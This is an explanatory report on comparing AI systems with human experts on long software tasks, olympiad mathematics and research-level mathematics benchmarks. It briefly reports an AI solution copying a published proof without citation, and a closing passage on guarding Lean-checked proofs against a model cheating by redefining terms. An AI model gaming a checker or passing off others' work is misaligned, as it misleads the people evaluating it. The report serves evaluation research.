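# Measuring AI against human experts on long mathematics and software tasks

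## What it means to compare an AI system with a human expert

AI developers, governments and independent testers often describe what an AI system can do by comparing it with people. A score of 70 on a test is easier to interpret if the reader knows that trained mathematicians average 55 on it, or that a programmer needs a full working day for its hardest item. A human baseline is a measurement of how well, or how fast, skilled people do the same task as the AI, and baseliners are the people whom evaluators pay to provide it. Many evaluators do not collect a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images and found one in only 49 of them.

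A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model is a trained program that takes in text or images and produces text, and evaluators may test it on a benchmark by itself. For longer tasks, they run the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools such as a terminal, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. Two agents that use the same model can score differently, so a claim that an agent's model matched an expert is partly a claim about the scaffold.

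### Two ways to compare

The older design gives people and AI the same problems and compares their scores. It suits contests, where human results already exist. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, for instance, evaluators can compare an AI's marks with those of several hundred contestants. The results are easy to understand, but tests become less useful as models improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the history of MMLU, a broad exam for language models with questions on everything from genetics to international law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score cannot go much above 93%, and the leading models have scored just below that since 2024. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models from one another. Its successors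 are harder, but nobody can say how much harder, because scores on different tests share no unit.

The newer design measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, which is called the task length. Evaluators pay skilled people to do tasks of very different sizes, record their times, and then give an agent the same tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) built the best-known version, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. In the shortest of their 170 tasks, a person answers a question in about a second. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, working out the rules for converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading program with custom code for a graphics processor takes eight hours. Agents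 succeed on most of the short tasks and few of the long ones. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the evaluators predict it will succeed half the time. Its 80% time horizon, defined the same way, is shorter.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common measure for very different tasks. The time a task takes a person tracks its difficulty for AI well on average, but the paper points out exceptions. AI models fail some spatial reasoning puzzles that people solve in moments, and they need hardly any time for some work that would take a person extremely long.

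The two designs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and never notices its mistakes. A contest has ten problems of three steps each and a three-hour limit. The agent gets all three steps right 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so it solves eight or nine problems. A typical contestant needs ten minutes per step and has time for only six problems, so the agent outscores most contestants.

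Now an employer gives the agent and the same contestants a job of 60 such steps, which is ten hours' work for a person. The agent's chance of getting through without an error is below 5%. The contestants slip more often than the agent does, but they notice, go back and repair the damage, and most of them deliver. The agent has an even chance at 13 or 14 steps, so its 50% time horizon is a little over two hours. Both results are correct. The contest rewarded speed and accuracy over short stretches; the job rewarded recovery from error, which the contest hardly called for. (Real agents do catch many of their own mistakes, and Kwa and colleagues attribute part of the growth in time horizons to exactly that.)

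### What every comparison has to settle

Under either design, someone must decide which people to test, how much time and money each side gets, which tools each may use, how many attempts count, and who grades the work. Any one of these choices can change the result substantially.

The term "human-level" is meaningful only if the evaluator specifies which humans. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attributes part of the contradictory news about AI and human ability to the fact that the comparison depends heavily on the tasks in the benchmark and the people in the sample. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample is reasonable for comparing AI with people in general, but useless for judging whether AI could do the work of a security engineer. METR hires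 professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average.

Even professionals differ widely in how long they take on the same task. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If the contractors' times were used, a repair that takes a maintainer half an hour would count as a task of two and a half to nine hours, and an agent that completed it would look more capable. The contractors were competent programmers but, like the agent, they had never seen the code before.

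Time limits and budgets deserve more attention than they get. Only one of the 49 human baselines in the *HumanVQA* audit had a stated time limit. An evaluator can give both sides the same number of hours, or let people take as long as they need and cap the amount of text the AI may process. These two approaches favour different sides. Budgets also limit how much human testing is possible. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, and Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. People with jobs might also struggle to find the time.

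Evaluators usually aim to give the person and the agent the same task description and the same access to outside help, but the comparison can still mislead. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recalls Firestone's distinction between performance and competence. A low score may reflect how the evaluator administered the task rather than a lack of ability. For example, a scaffold that cuts off long error messages handicaps an agent much as a faulty screen would handicap a person. Before recording scores, evaluators therefore adjust the scaffold and instructions until the model performs as well as it can, a process called elicitation.

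The number of attempts matters more for AI than for people because repeating an AI run is cheap. An agent that solves a task on one try in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. Whether that counts as success depends on whether anyone can identify a correct attempt. METR gives each agent six independent runs at a task and estimates its success rate from all six, not just the best. For people, METR usually bases a task's length only on the times of those who finished it, so human failures are left out of the timing, while an agent's failures lower its score.

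The comparison also requires someone or something to grade the work. Most benchmarks for long tasks rely on automatic checks, which are cheap to run and consistent but restrict the benchmark to tasks whose results a program can check. Software that passes every automatic test may still be code that no maintainer would accept. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

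Readers can account for these choices only if the evaluator discloses them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to report how many people took part, how they were recruited, the uncertainty in the human result, and any important differences between the human test and the AI's. The same information could also be reported for mathematics and software tests.

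### Why a time horizon is not a running time

In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) defines the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. The hours therefore measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they write in one go what a programmer builds up by trial and error. A two-hour task may occupy an agent for well under an hour. Press accounts tend to introduce the horizon as a measure of how long an agent can keep working. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes it as "how long they could work before getting stuck". This misreading is easy to make because the unit is hours, and METR has rejected it more than once.

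*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so the length of a run often reflects error. METR does not count a task as long just because it contains many problems. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. METR uses "long task" to mean something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

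METR compares its baseliners to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, and its tasks are mostly self-contained software work with a clear test of success. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can do anything a colleague does in a day. In a follow-up study, METR found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

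### The position in December 2026, and what depends on it

Impressions from 2024 are badly out of date. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o1 could complete tasks that took a programmer about 40 minutes. By February 2026, according to METR figures cited by Lee, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that took 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. Models have kept improving since, and in mathematics AI systems have gone beyond competition problems to prove famous conjectures. METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises press coverage of that update, reports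 that exponential growth continues on tasks where a program can check the result, while work that requires judgment lags behind. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models were "borderline above the bar" and those of a year ago were clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's capability index, on actual tasks from Epoch, a research institute. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

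These comparisons inform decisions about whether a model is safe to train further or release. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to measured capabilities. Developers are often most worried about a model's ability to do a skilled person's job, such as breaking into a protected network or carrying out AI research. Exam scores are weak evidence of that ability. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic's own policy includes a threshold for such acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses it when capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much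 to the research, and AI's own work is a plausible cause.

A faulty comparison can mislead such a decision in either direction. Slow human baseliners make a model look stronger than it is, which may lead a company to hold back something harmless. A clumsy scaffold or a tight budget hides an ability that users will later discover, which is the worse mistake for safety. A cautious decision-maker therefore wants an evaluation to establish an upper bound, a level of capability that the model demonstrably does not exceed, but upper bounds have become hard to get. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish one. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely on past trends and information from Anthropic as well as its own tests.

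## How AI is scored against contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students under 20. Countries send teams of up to six, but each contestant works alone. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. They may use pens, rulers and compasses but no books, calculators or computers. Each problem carries seven points, for a maximum of 42. The problems must be new, which makes the contest attractive for testing AI: a model trained before the contest cannot have memorised the solutions. (When test problems or their solutions do appear in a model's training data, evaluators speak of contamination.)

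Medals depend on rank. Normally at most half of the contestants receive one, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold. The jury, made up of the team leaders and a chair, decides the cut-offs after the marking, and they vary from year to year. Gold required at least 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. "Gold-medal level" therefore describes a rank among the contestants who sat a particular year's problems.

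### How coordinators mark a proof

Contestants at the IMO have to write out proofs, which markers called coordinators judge, and an answer alone earns little. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) describes how the marking works. vEnhance is a pseudonym of Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team and marked at both contests. The coordinators for a problem first try to solve it themselves. Then, before seeing any contestant's work, they must write a marking scheme that sets how many points each kind of partial progress earns. Each team's leader and the coordinators read the scripts separately, then meet to agree on a score. The leader makes the best honest case for the student, while the coordinators try to treat all countries alike. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator and finally to the jury.

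The fifth problem of 2024 illustrates what the scheme rewards. A snail called Turbo has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Whenever Turbo meets a monster, it returns to the top and starts again, remembering what it has found. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing.

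The answer is three attempts, which anyone might guess. To prove that three are enough, Turbo the snail can use the first attempt to walk along the second row until it finds the monster there. If this monster is not at the edge of the grid, the two squares diagonally below it cannot both hide monsters, because the third row has only one. Turbo can try the left side and, if that fails, the right. It then steps back underneath the first monster and walks down that column, which it now knows to be safe. If the first monster is at the edge, only one side is open and Turbo needs a cleverer route. The marking scheme gave one point for the idea in the easy case and another for the idea in the hard case. Most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7, so a contestant with the right answer and half of a good argument typically got one point.

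Marking schemes can also be strict. In 2025 vEnhance had to call over the problem captain several times to assure a team leader that the marking really was that strict. The schemes stay confidential, which matters when comparing an AI's marks with a contestant's. A few weeks before the contest, Joseph Myers argued in an online discussion among users of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, that a proper comparison needs the same schemes as for human scripts (Myers and Buzzard, 2025). He said AI developers should therefore already have been asking the organisers to have some coordinators mark their entries.

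### From days of computing to full marks

| System and year | Score (gold cut-off) | Time and tools | Attempts | Marked or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | 28 (29) | Two to three days; formal proofs, after people translated the problems | Many, with a computer check on each proof | Two mathematicians, using the contest's criteria |
| OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 | 35 (35) | Two sessions of 4.5 hours; no tools | One submission per problem | Three former IMO medallists |
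| Google's Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | 35 (35) | Official time limit; proofs in ordinary language | One submission per problem, after parallel exploration | IMO coordinators |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0, 2026 | 42 (29) | Set time limit; no human intervention | Not stated | IMO organisers, by the company's account |
| Huawei's Celia, 2026 | 42 (29) | Set time limit | Not stated | Huawei |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 42 (29) | 256,000-token output limit; no tools | One, with one solution resampled | Anthropic |
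| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2026 | 30 (29) | 12 cents of computing; run inside a coding tool | One reported run | Blind grading for the tool's maker |

Google DeepMind's 2024 entry worked very differently from a contestant. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and AlphaProof then searched for proofs that Lean would accept. Because Lean rejects faulty proofs automatically, the program could make any number of failed attempts without submitting a faulty proof. Scientific American reported that the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former gold medallists, marked the results by the standard for contestants and gave the system 28 points, one short of gold. It solved four problems completely and missed two in combinatorics, including the snail problem.

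A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind entered language models that read the official questions and wrote proofs in ordinary prose. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei described testing the company's model in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Three former medallists marked the model's proofs. According to Scientific American, only 26 of the 630 contestants beat its score of 35 points, and five of them had full marks. Google's system also scored 35, as did 45 contestants. That was the minimum for gold, so either system would have received a silver with one point less.

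Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the technology had advanced less than the headlines implied. It uses Evan Chen's difficulty ratings for olympiad problems, on which a 50 is brutal. Both systems solved the same five problems, rated 5 to 25, and failed to solve the sixth, rated 50. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 a version of Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the American olympiad. The new systems' scores of 35 points therefore placed their ability somewhere between 25 and 50 on the difficulty scale, which is a wide range. Epoch AI saw the real progress in reliability, because each system had one submission per problem and made no logical slip in five proofs.

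The written solutions also show that a problem's difficulty can differ for people and AI. The first problem, about covering a triangle of points with lines, was the easiest for contestants. A person can quickly reduce it to a very small case by looking at a side of the triangle. The two systems needed paragraphs of algebra to make the same reduction, and none of the publicly available models in a separate test solved the problem.

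In 2026, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), both got perfect scores, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse report published by GMA News. Seven of the 666 contestants also got perfect scores. That is about 1%, close to the share in 2025, so the AI systems' perfect scores were not due to an unusually easy exam. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, adds that dots-note-3.0 was still in testing and was the lightest of the three models in its family.

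### Who did the marking

Xiaohongshu said it sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Huawei announced its score without naming a grader. The organisers gave the companies the problems only after the contestants had finished, and required answers within a time limit.

Other full marks in July 2026 came from people who ran models themselves. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for all four. MindStudio's *Claude Opus 5 benchmarks explained* says that Anthropic asked its model for a rigorous, self-contained proof of each problem, with no tools and a cap on the length of its output. One attempt reached the cap, and Anthropic ran that problem again with the model set to think less. Contestants who run out of time don't get a second attempt, but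 the rerun probably didn't favour the model, since it solved the problem only when set to think less.

Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* is the most informative of the unofficial tests. Cline makes a coding tool, so it has an interest in striking results, but it ran eight models on all six problems, hid the models' names from the graders, and shared the full records of the runs. The cheap open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash got 30 points, only one above the gold cut-off, so a second run might well have earned silver.

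Graders at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) disagreed about what official marking of AI results meant. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, announced "the first official gold-level performance grading for an AI system" in a post that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his weblog. The Express Tribune also reported that IMO judges had certified the results of the companies that cooperated with the contest. But the essay *IMO 2025* (2025) calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few individual coordinators, as the contest's markers are called, is very different from marking through channels that all the officials endorse. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to assess proofs on the spot.

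These accounts are compatible, since competent people read the proofs but nobody put them through the whole procedure of leaders, captains and jury. This makes little practical difference for the 2025 results, because a complete proof gets seven points under any sensible scheme, and OpenAI and Google both published theirs for anyone to check. It would matter a great deal for a system with half-finished proofs, because a grader cannot tell whether such a proof deserves one point or three without the confidential scheme and a comparison with other scripts.

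### Is the comparison fair?

Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and former gold medallist, raised the best-known objection in July 2025, and Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* was among those that discussed it. Tao imagined a team leader who gives the six students days instead of hours, or rewrites the questions in a more convenient form. The students work on each problem together, and the leader submits only the best of their solutions. If none is good enough, the team withdraws without anyone learning that it took part. Students who would have missed a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold under these. Tao was wary of comparing one AI with another, let alone with contestants, unless someone other than the competitors had chosen the testing method. He declined to comment on self-reported results whose method had not been public beforehand.

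Google's 2025 system explored many lines of argument in parallel before settling on an answer. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that the system had also received good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints on how to approach IMO questions. A limit of four and a half hours does little to restrict such a system, because a developer with more computers can fit more work into the same time.

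Parallel attempts raise a score only if someone, or the model itself, can pick out a correct proof. A model that proves a certain problem in 10% of its attempts has a 97% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 32, but if it picks one of the 32 at random, its chance of submitting a correct one is still 10%. If the model picks its best proof without outside help, the score reflects an ability that users can also use, but if a person who knows the solution picks, the score partly reflects that person's knowledge. The single submission in 2025 kept graders from selecting among attempts, but outsiders could not confirm what the companies did before submitting.

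Supporters of the AI results can fairly answer that contestants also practice on old problems and learn standard tricks, which is comparable to getting general advice in a prompt. Specific advice would be different, and without the prompts, outsiders could not check whether any was given. One commenter on the coordinator's post said that including the number 6 anywhere in the instructions for the fourth problem would be cheating. OpenAI and Google both said they had given no such hints.

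The objection about withdrawal is harder to answer. As the same coordinator points out, a contestant who scores zero still appears in the published results, whereas a company can keep a poor score private. Readers therefore cannot tell how many AI attempts failed. In 2025 Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, sensibly said that the IMO could confirm that a proof was correct, but not how a company had produced it, how much computing it had used or whether people had helped.

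Google and OpenAI also disagreed over the timing of their announcements. The organisers had asked the cooperating companies to hold back their results until 28 July so that the students would get attention first. OpenAI announced its score right after the closing ceremony. Hassabis said that Google had waited out of respect for the IMO's request, and later received permission to publish. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that the company had spoken to a member of the IMO's board beforehand. The dispute shows how informal the arrangements were, though it does not affect any scores.

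By July 2026, the objection that AI needs expensive computing to win gold had become much weaker. High spending on computing may have helped the first systems win gold, but Cline achieved a gold-level score for 12 cents. The same exercise with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost roughly $17, about 140 times as much. Unofficial tests by several outsiders also make it less likely that the 2026 scores depend on a hidden advantage at one company.

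Neither the IMO's general regulations nor those for 2026 contain a clause on AI entries. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a separate contest for school students, shows what such rules could look like. IOAI (2026) published its rules for AI entries before its August contest. AI developers had to register by 15 July, received the tasks at the start of each human round, and had a six-hour window for submissions on each of two days. Advance registration is the most useful of these rules because it records who entered as well as who succeeded. An organiser should also be independent of the entrants. IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* names OpenAI as a Diamond sponsor of the IMO Association. There is no sign that sponsorship has influenced any marking, but it could raise doubts about the association's impartiality if it refereed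 between AI companies.

### Grading proofs outside the contest

Most tests of mathematical ability are not marked by IMO coordinators. For years evaluators preferred contests such as the AIME, an American exam whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999, because a program can mark it instantly. By early 2025 the best models scored as well on it as top human competitors. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) then tested several of these models on the six problems of the new USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs, as the IMO does. Expert human judges marked the solutions within hours of the problems' release. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and every other model scored below 5%.

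The contrast arose because the AIME grades only the final answer, while an olympiad also grades the proof. A model can find the right number by working out a few small cases and trusting the pattern, or by assuming something that happens to be true. Both are respectable ways to find an answer, and both earn full credit on the AIME. At an olympiad, the unproved assumption is often what contestants must prove. The answer "three" to the Turbo problem would have earned full credit on an answer-only test and almost nothing under vEnhance's table. The models also presented faulty proofs confidently, so readers could not rely on them to point out the gaps.

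Members of the same group at ETH Zurich run MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions soon after the problems appear, to avoid contamination. The project's paper, *MathArena* (2025), covers more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the top 1% of human participants on the competitions overall, but no model reached 40% on the 2025 IMO. A bronze medal required 19 points, or 45%, so the public models missed it. Two unreleased models reached gold that summer.

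Even those scores benefited from a selection process. Epoch AI explains that for each of its four attempts at an IMO problem, a model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, and only the winner went to the human judges. MathArena's staff said informally that this raised performance considerably. A user who asked the same model once would have seen worse results.

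Human grading is slow and expensive, and graders sometimes disagree. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck et al., 2025), a collection of several thousand human-graded AI proofs, found that two judges of the same proof agreed about nine times in ten on whether it was correct. Graders have more room to disagree about partial credit, which is why the IMO spends so much effort on marking schemes and meetings. A difference of a point or two out of 42 between AI systems graded by different people is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

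Evaluators have therefore turned to models as graders. In an early attempt, Petrov and colleagues asked models to mark the USAMO solutions, but the models accepted unjustified steps and inflated some scores by a factor of up to 20. Lenient grading distorts the scores of weak proofs most, because a proof that deserves full marks cannot be overrated. Later graders were much better, and MathArena's current method gives them a rubric from human experts. According to LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026*, a results page that follows this method, two strong models mark each proof separately and the lower score counts.

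Taking the lower score is a sensible precaution, but it may help less than it seems to. If each grader wrongly passed a flawed proof one time in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would pass it only one time in 25. But models learn from similar text and tend to accept the same arguments, so their mistakes are probably related, and people still need to check a sample. With that reservation, scores have risen sharply in a year. Nearly every model scored below 5% on the contest in 2025, and the page now lists 36 points out of 42 (86%) for MiniMax M3, a result its developer reported.

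### What a perfect score can no longer measure

When two systems both score the maximum of 42, the IMO cannot show which is better. Opus 5 got full marks, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company's strongest generally available model in July 2026. The lightest model in Xiaohongshu's family and all four models that Das tried also got full marks. At lower scores, the IMO can still separate cheap models from expensive ones, as Cline's results illustrate.

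A single perfect score is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. A model with a 90% chance of solving each IMO problem, independently of the others, has a 53% chance of solving all six (0.9⁶). Even a model with a 61% chance on each problem would get full marks about one time in twenty. Perfect scores from several models make a low success rate unlikely for the group, but they do not establish that any one of them would repeat the result next year. Evaluators would have to run that model many times on many new problems to establish this, and the IMO provides only six new problems a year.

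Somebody has already solved each olympiad problem, the jury has judged it suitable for school students, and its statement contains everything the solver needs. Wei estimated that a top contestant needs about 100 minutes for an IMO problem and ten minutes for an AIME problem. Contestants have one morning for three IMO problems, or an hour and a half each. A comment quoted in Willison (2025) contrasted that with the months or years that good research takes, so an olympiad score is weak evidence about work of that length.

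## Mathematics harder than competitions

A talented school student can solve an olympiad problem in a morning. Once models could do the same, evaluators needed problems that take specialists days or months, and a way to grade the solutions.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced its benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians write original problems for it, and other experts vet them. Epoch keeps all but twelve of the problems private to keep the solutions out of training data. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

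A model may reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression, and earns one point or none. Each attempt is limited to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and after 660,000 the model must answer. As on the AIME, a correct guess earns full marks, although problem writers can make guessing harder by asking for a large or complicated number.

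Expert vetting missed many errors, and until June 2026 a strong model could lose points for a correct answer. In May an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, which left 338.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and many of the contributing mathematicians did not know this. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and can see the solutions to all but a held-out set of 50, for which it receives only the statements. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and did not yet have that permission when it announced the benchmark.

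GPT-5.2 Pro once held the Tier 4 record with 31%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved 5 of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had (18%) and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had held back (50%). This is evidence against the concern that OpenAI could train its models on the answers, since doing so should have produced the opposite pattern, unless the held-back problems happened to be much easier.

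OpenAI has since reported a Tier 4 score of 98% in its announcement of a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*. That leaves about one problem unsolved, so the benchmark was saturated within two years of its launch. Part of the rise may come from the corrections to the benchmark, since GPT-5.2 Pro was tested on the faulty version.

### Forty people against one model

In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to measure how well people do on FrontierMath. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts took part, in eight teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours for 23 questions and could use the internet and write code, but could not consult AI or anyone outside their team. Epoch's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compares their results with those of OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, which performed as well as the best models at the time.

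| Comparison | People | AI | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 22% | AI, by less than one question |
| Team at the top of the usual range | 26% | 22% | People, by one question |
| Questions that at least one team solved | 35% | 22% | People, by three questions |
| Average team, reweighted to the full benchmark's mix of difficulty | About 30% | About 37% | AI |
| The same reweighted team against the AI's actual score on the full benchmark | About 30% | 19% | People |

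The average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had experts in all four advanced fields. The combined score overstates it, because it gives people eight attempts and the AI one. If each team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each question, the eight teams together would have solved about 81% of the questions. They solved 35%, so most of the questions were too hard for every team that day.

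Epoch also chose questions that suited the participants' backgrounds, because it wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge. A random sample of the benchmark would have included more fields they had never studied. The time limit, however, put participants at a disadvantage. The AI needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one. Epoch estimated the human baseline on the full benchmark at 30–50%, a range that comes more from disagreement about what to count than from uncertainty about what happened. Scores have now reached 98% on the hardest tier, so the best models come out ahead whichever human figure is used.

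### Unpublished research questions

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) wrote *First Proof* to test AI on ten questions that had come up in their own mathematical research. They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never posted the proofs anywhere. They put encrypted solutions online, let anyone try the questions, and released the solutions about a week later.

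This first batch had no formal grading. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, some submitted answers were nearly impossible to check. It was also sometimes hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done and how much the mathematicians prompting it had done.

The organisers therefore ran the second batch themselves, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. Contributors supplied ten new problems with proofs of up to eight pages. Four AI systems each had 24 hours and no human help after the start. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro ran on a single prompt, while academic teams in Zurich and Aarhus, at UCLA and at Princeton entered scaffolds built around public models. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions as a journal would, without knowing which system wrote each one.

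A solution passed if referees found it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems were solved to this standard by at least one system. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best single system solved six or seven. These results probably understate how often AI can settle the small questions that arise in research, because the organisers wanted problems without a standard solution, and none of the models in their preliminary tests had solved any of the ten.

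A solution passed if its mathematics was correct or nearly correct, but the referees had other complaints. Three systems solved a problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a similar result. One followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same labels, without citing it. The organisers note that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism. Other solutions explained routine steps in great detail but treated the hard ones superficially.

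ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 to run on all ten problems, while the UCLA scaffold, which called the same model many times, cost $4,799. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a scaffold can improve on its base model, but at a substantial price.

### Problems that nobody has solved

The solution to a solved problem can always leak, and solving the problem again adds nothing to mathematics. Epoch's next benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. A program can still mark an answer if it is easy to check. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Nobody knew of one when Epoch added the problem, but a computer can check a proposed grid in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

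This format excludes most of mathematics, because most open problems call for a general proof rather than an object. Some of the included problems may also have no solution that the program could accept, because the object they ask for does not exist. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that this is true of 10% to 40% of the problems. Epoch gives no percentage scores and retires each problem once someone has solved it.

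Deciding who solved a problem has been harder than checking the solution. According to the change log for the open problems on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, in August 2026 Epoch marked a famous algebra problem as solved by humans because one of the solvers said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. The next day, it provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, although the credit went to three people and Anthropic's model Claude. In September, Epoch added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that AI did not solve alone.

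### Replacing the referee with a proof checker

Lean, the proof-checking language that Google DeepMind's 2024 olympiad entry used, lets a program mark general proofs as well. Someone writes the conjecture as a formal statement. The model then writes a proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this method. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Any solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. A model may prove or disprove a conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a fair task.

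Because a model might cheat, a separate checker called Comparator holds a trusted copy of the statement. It confirms that the model has proved exactly that statement, has not redefined any term to make it trivial, and has used only Lean's standard axioms. Comparator then runs the whole proof through the kernel again, isolated from the computer the model worked on.

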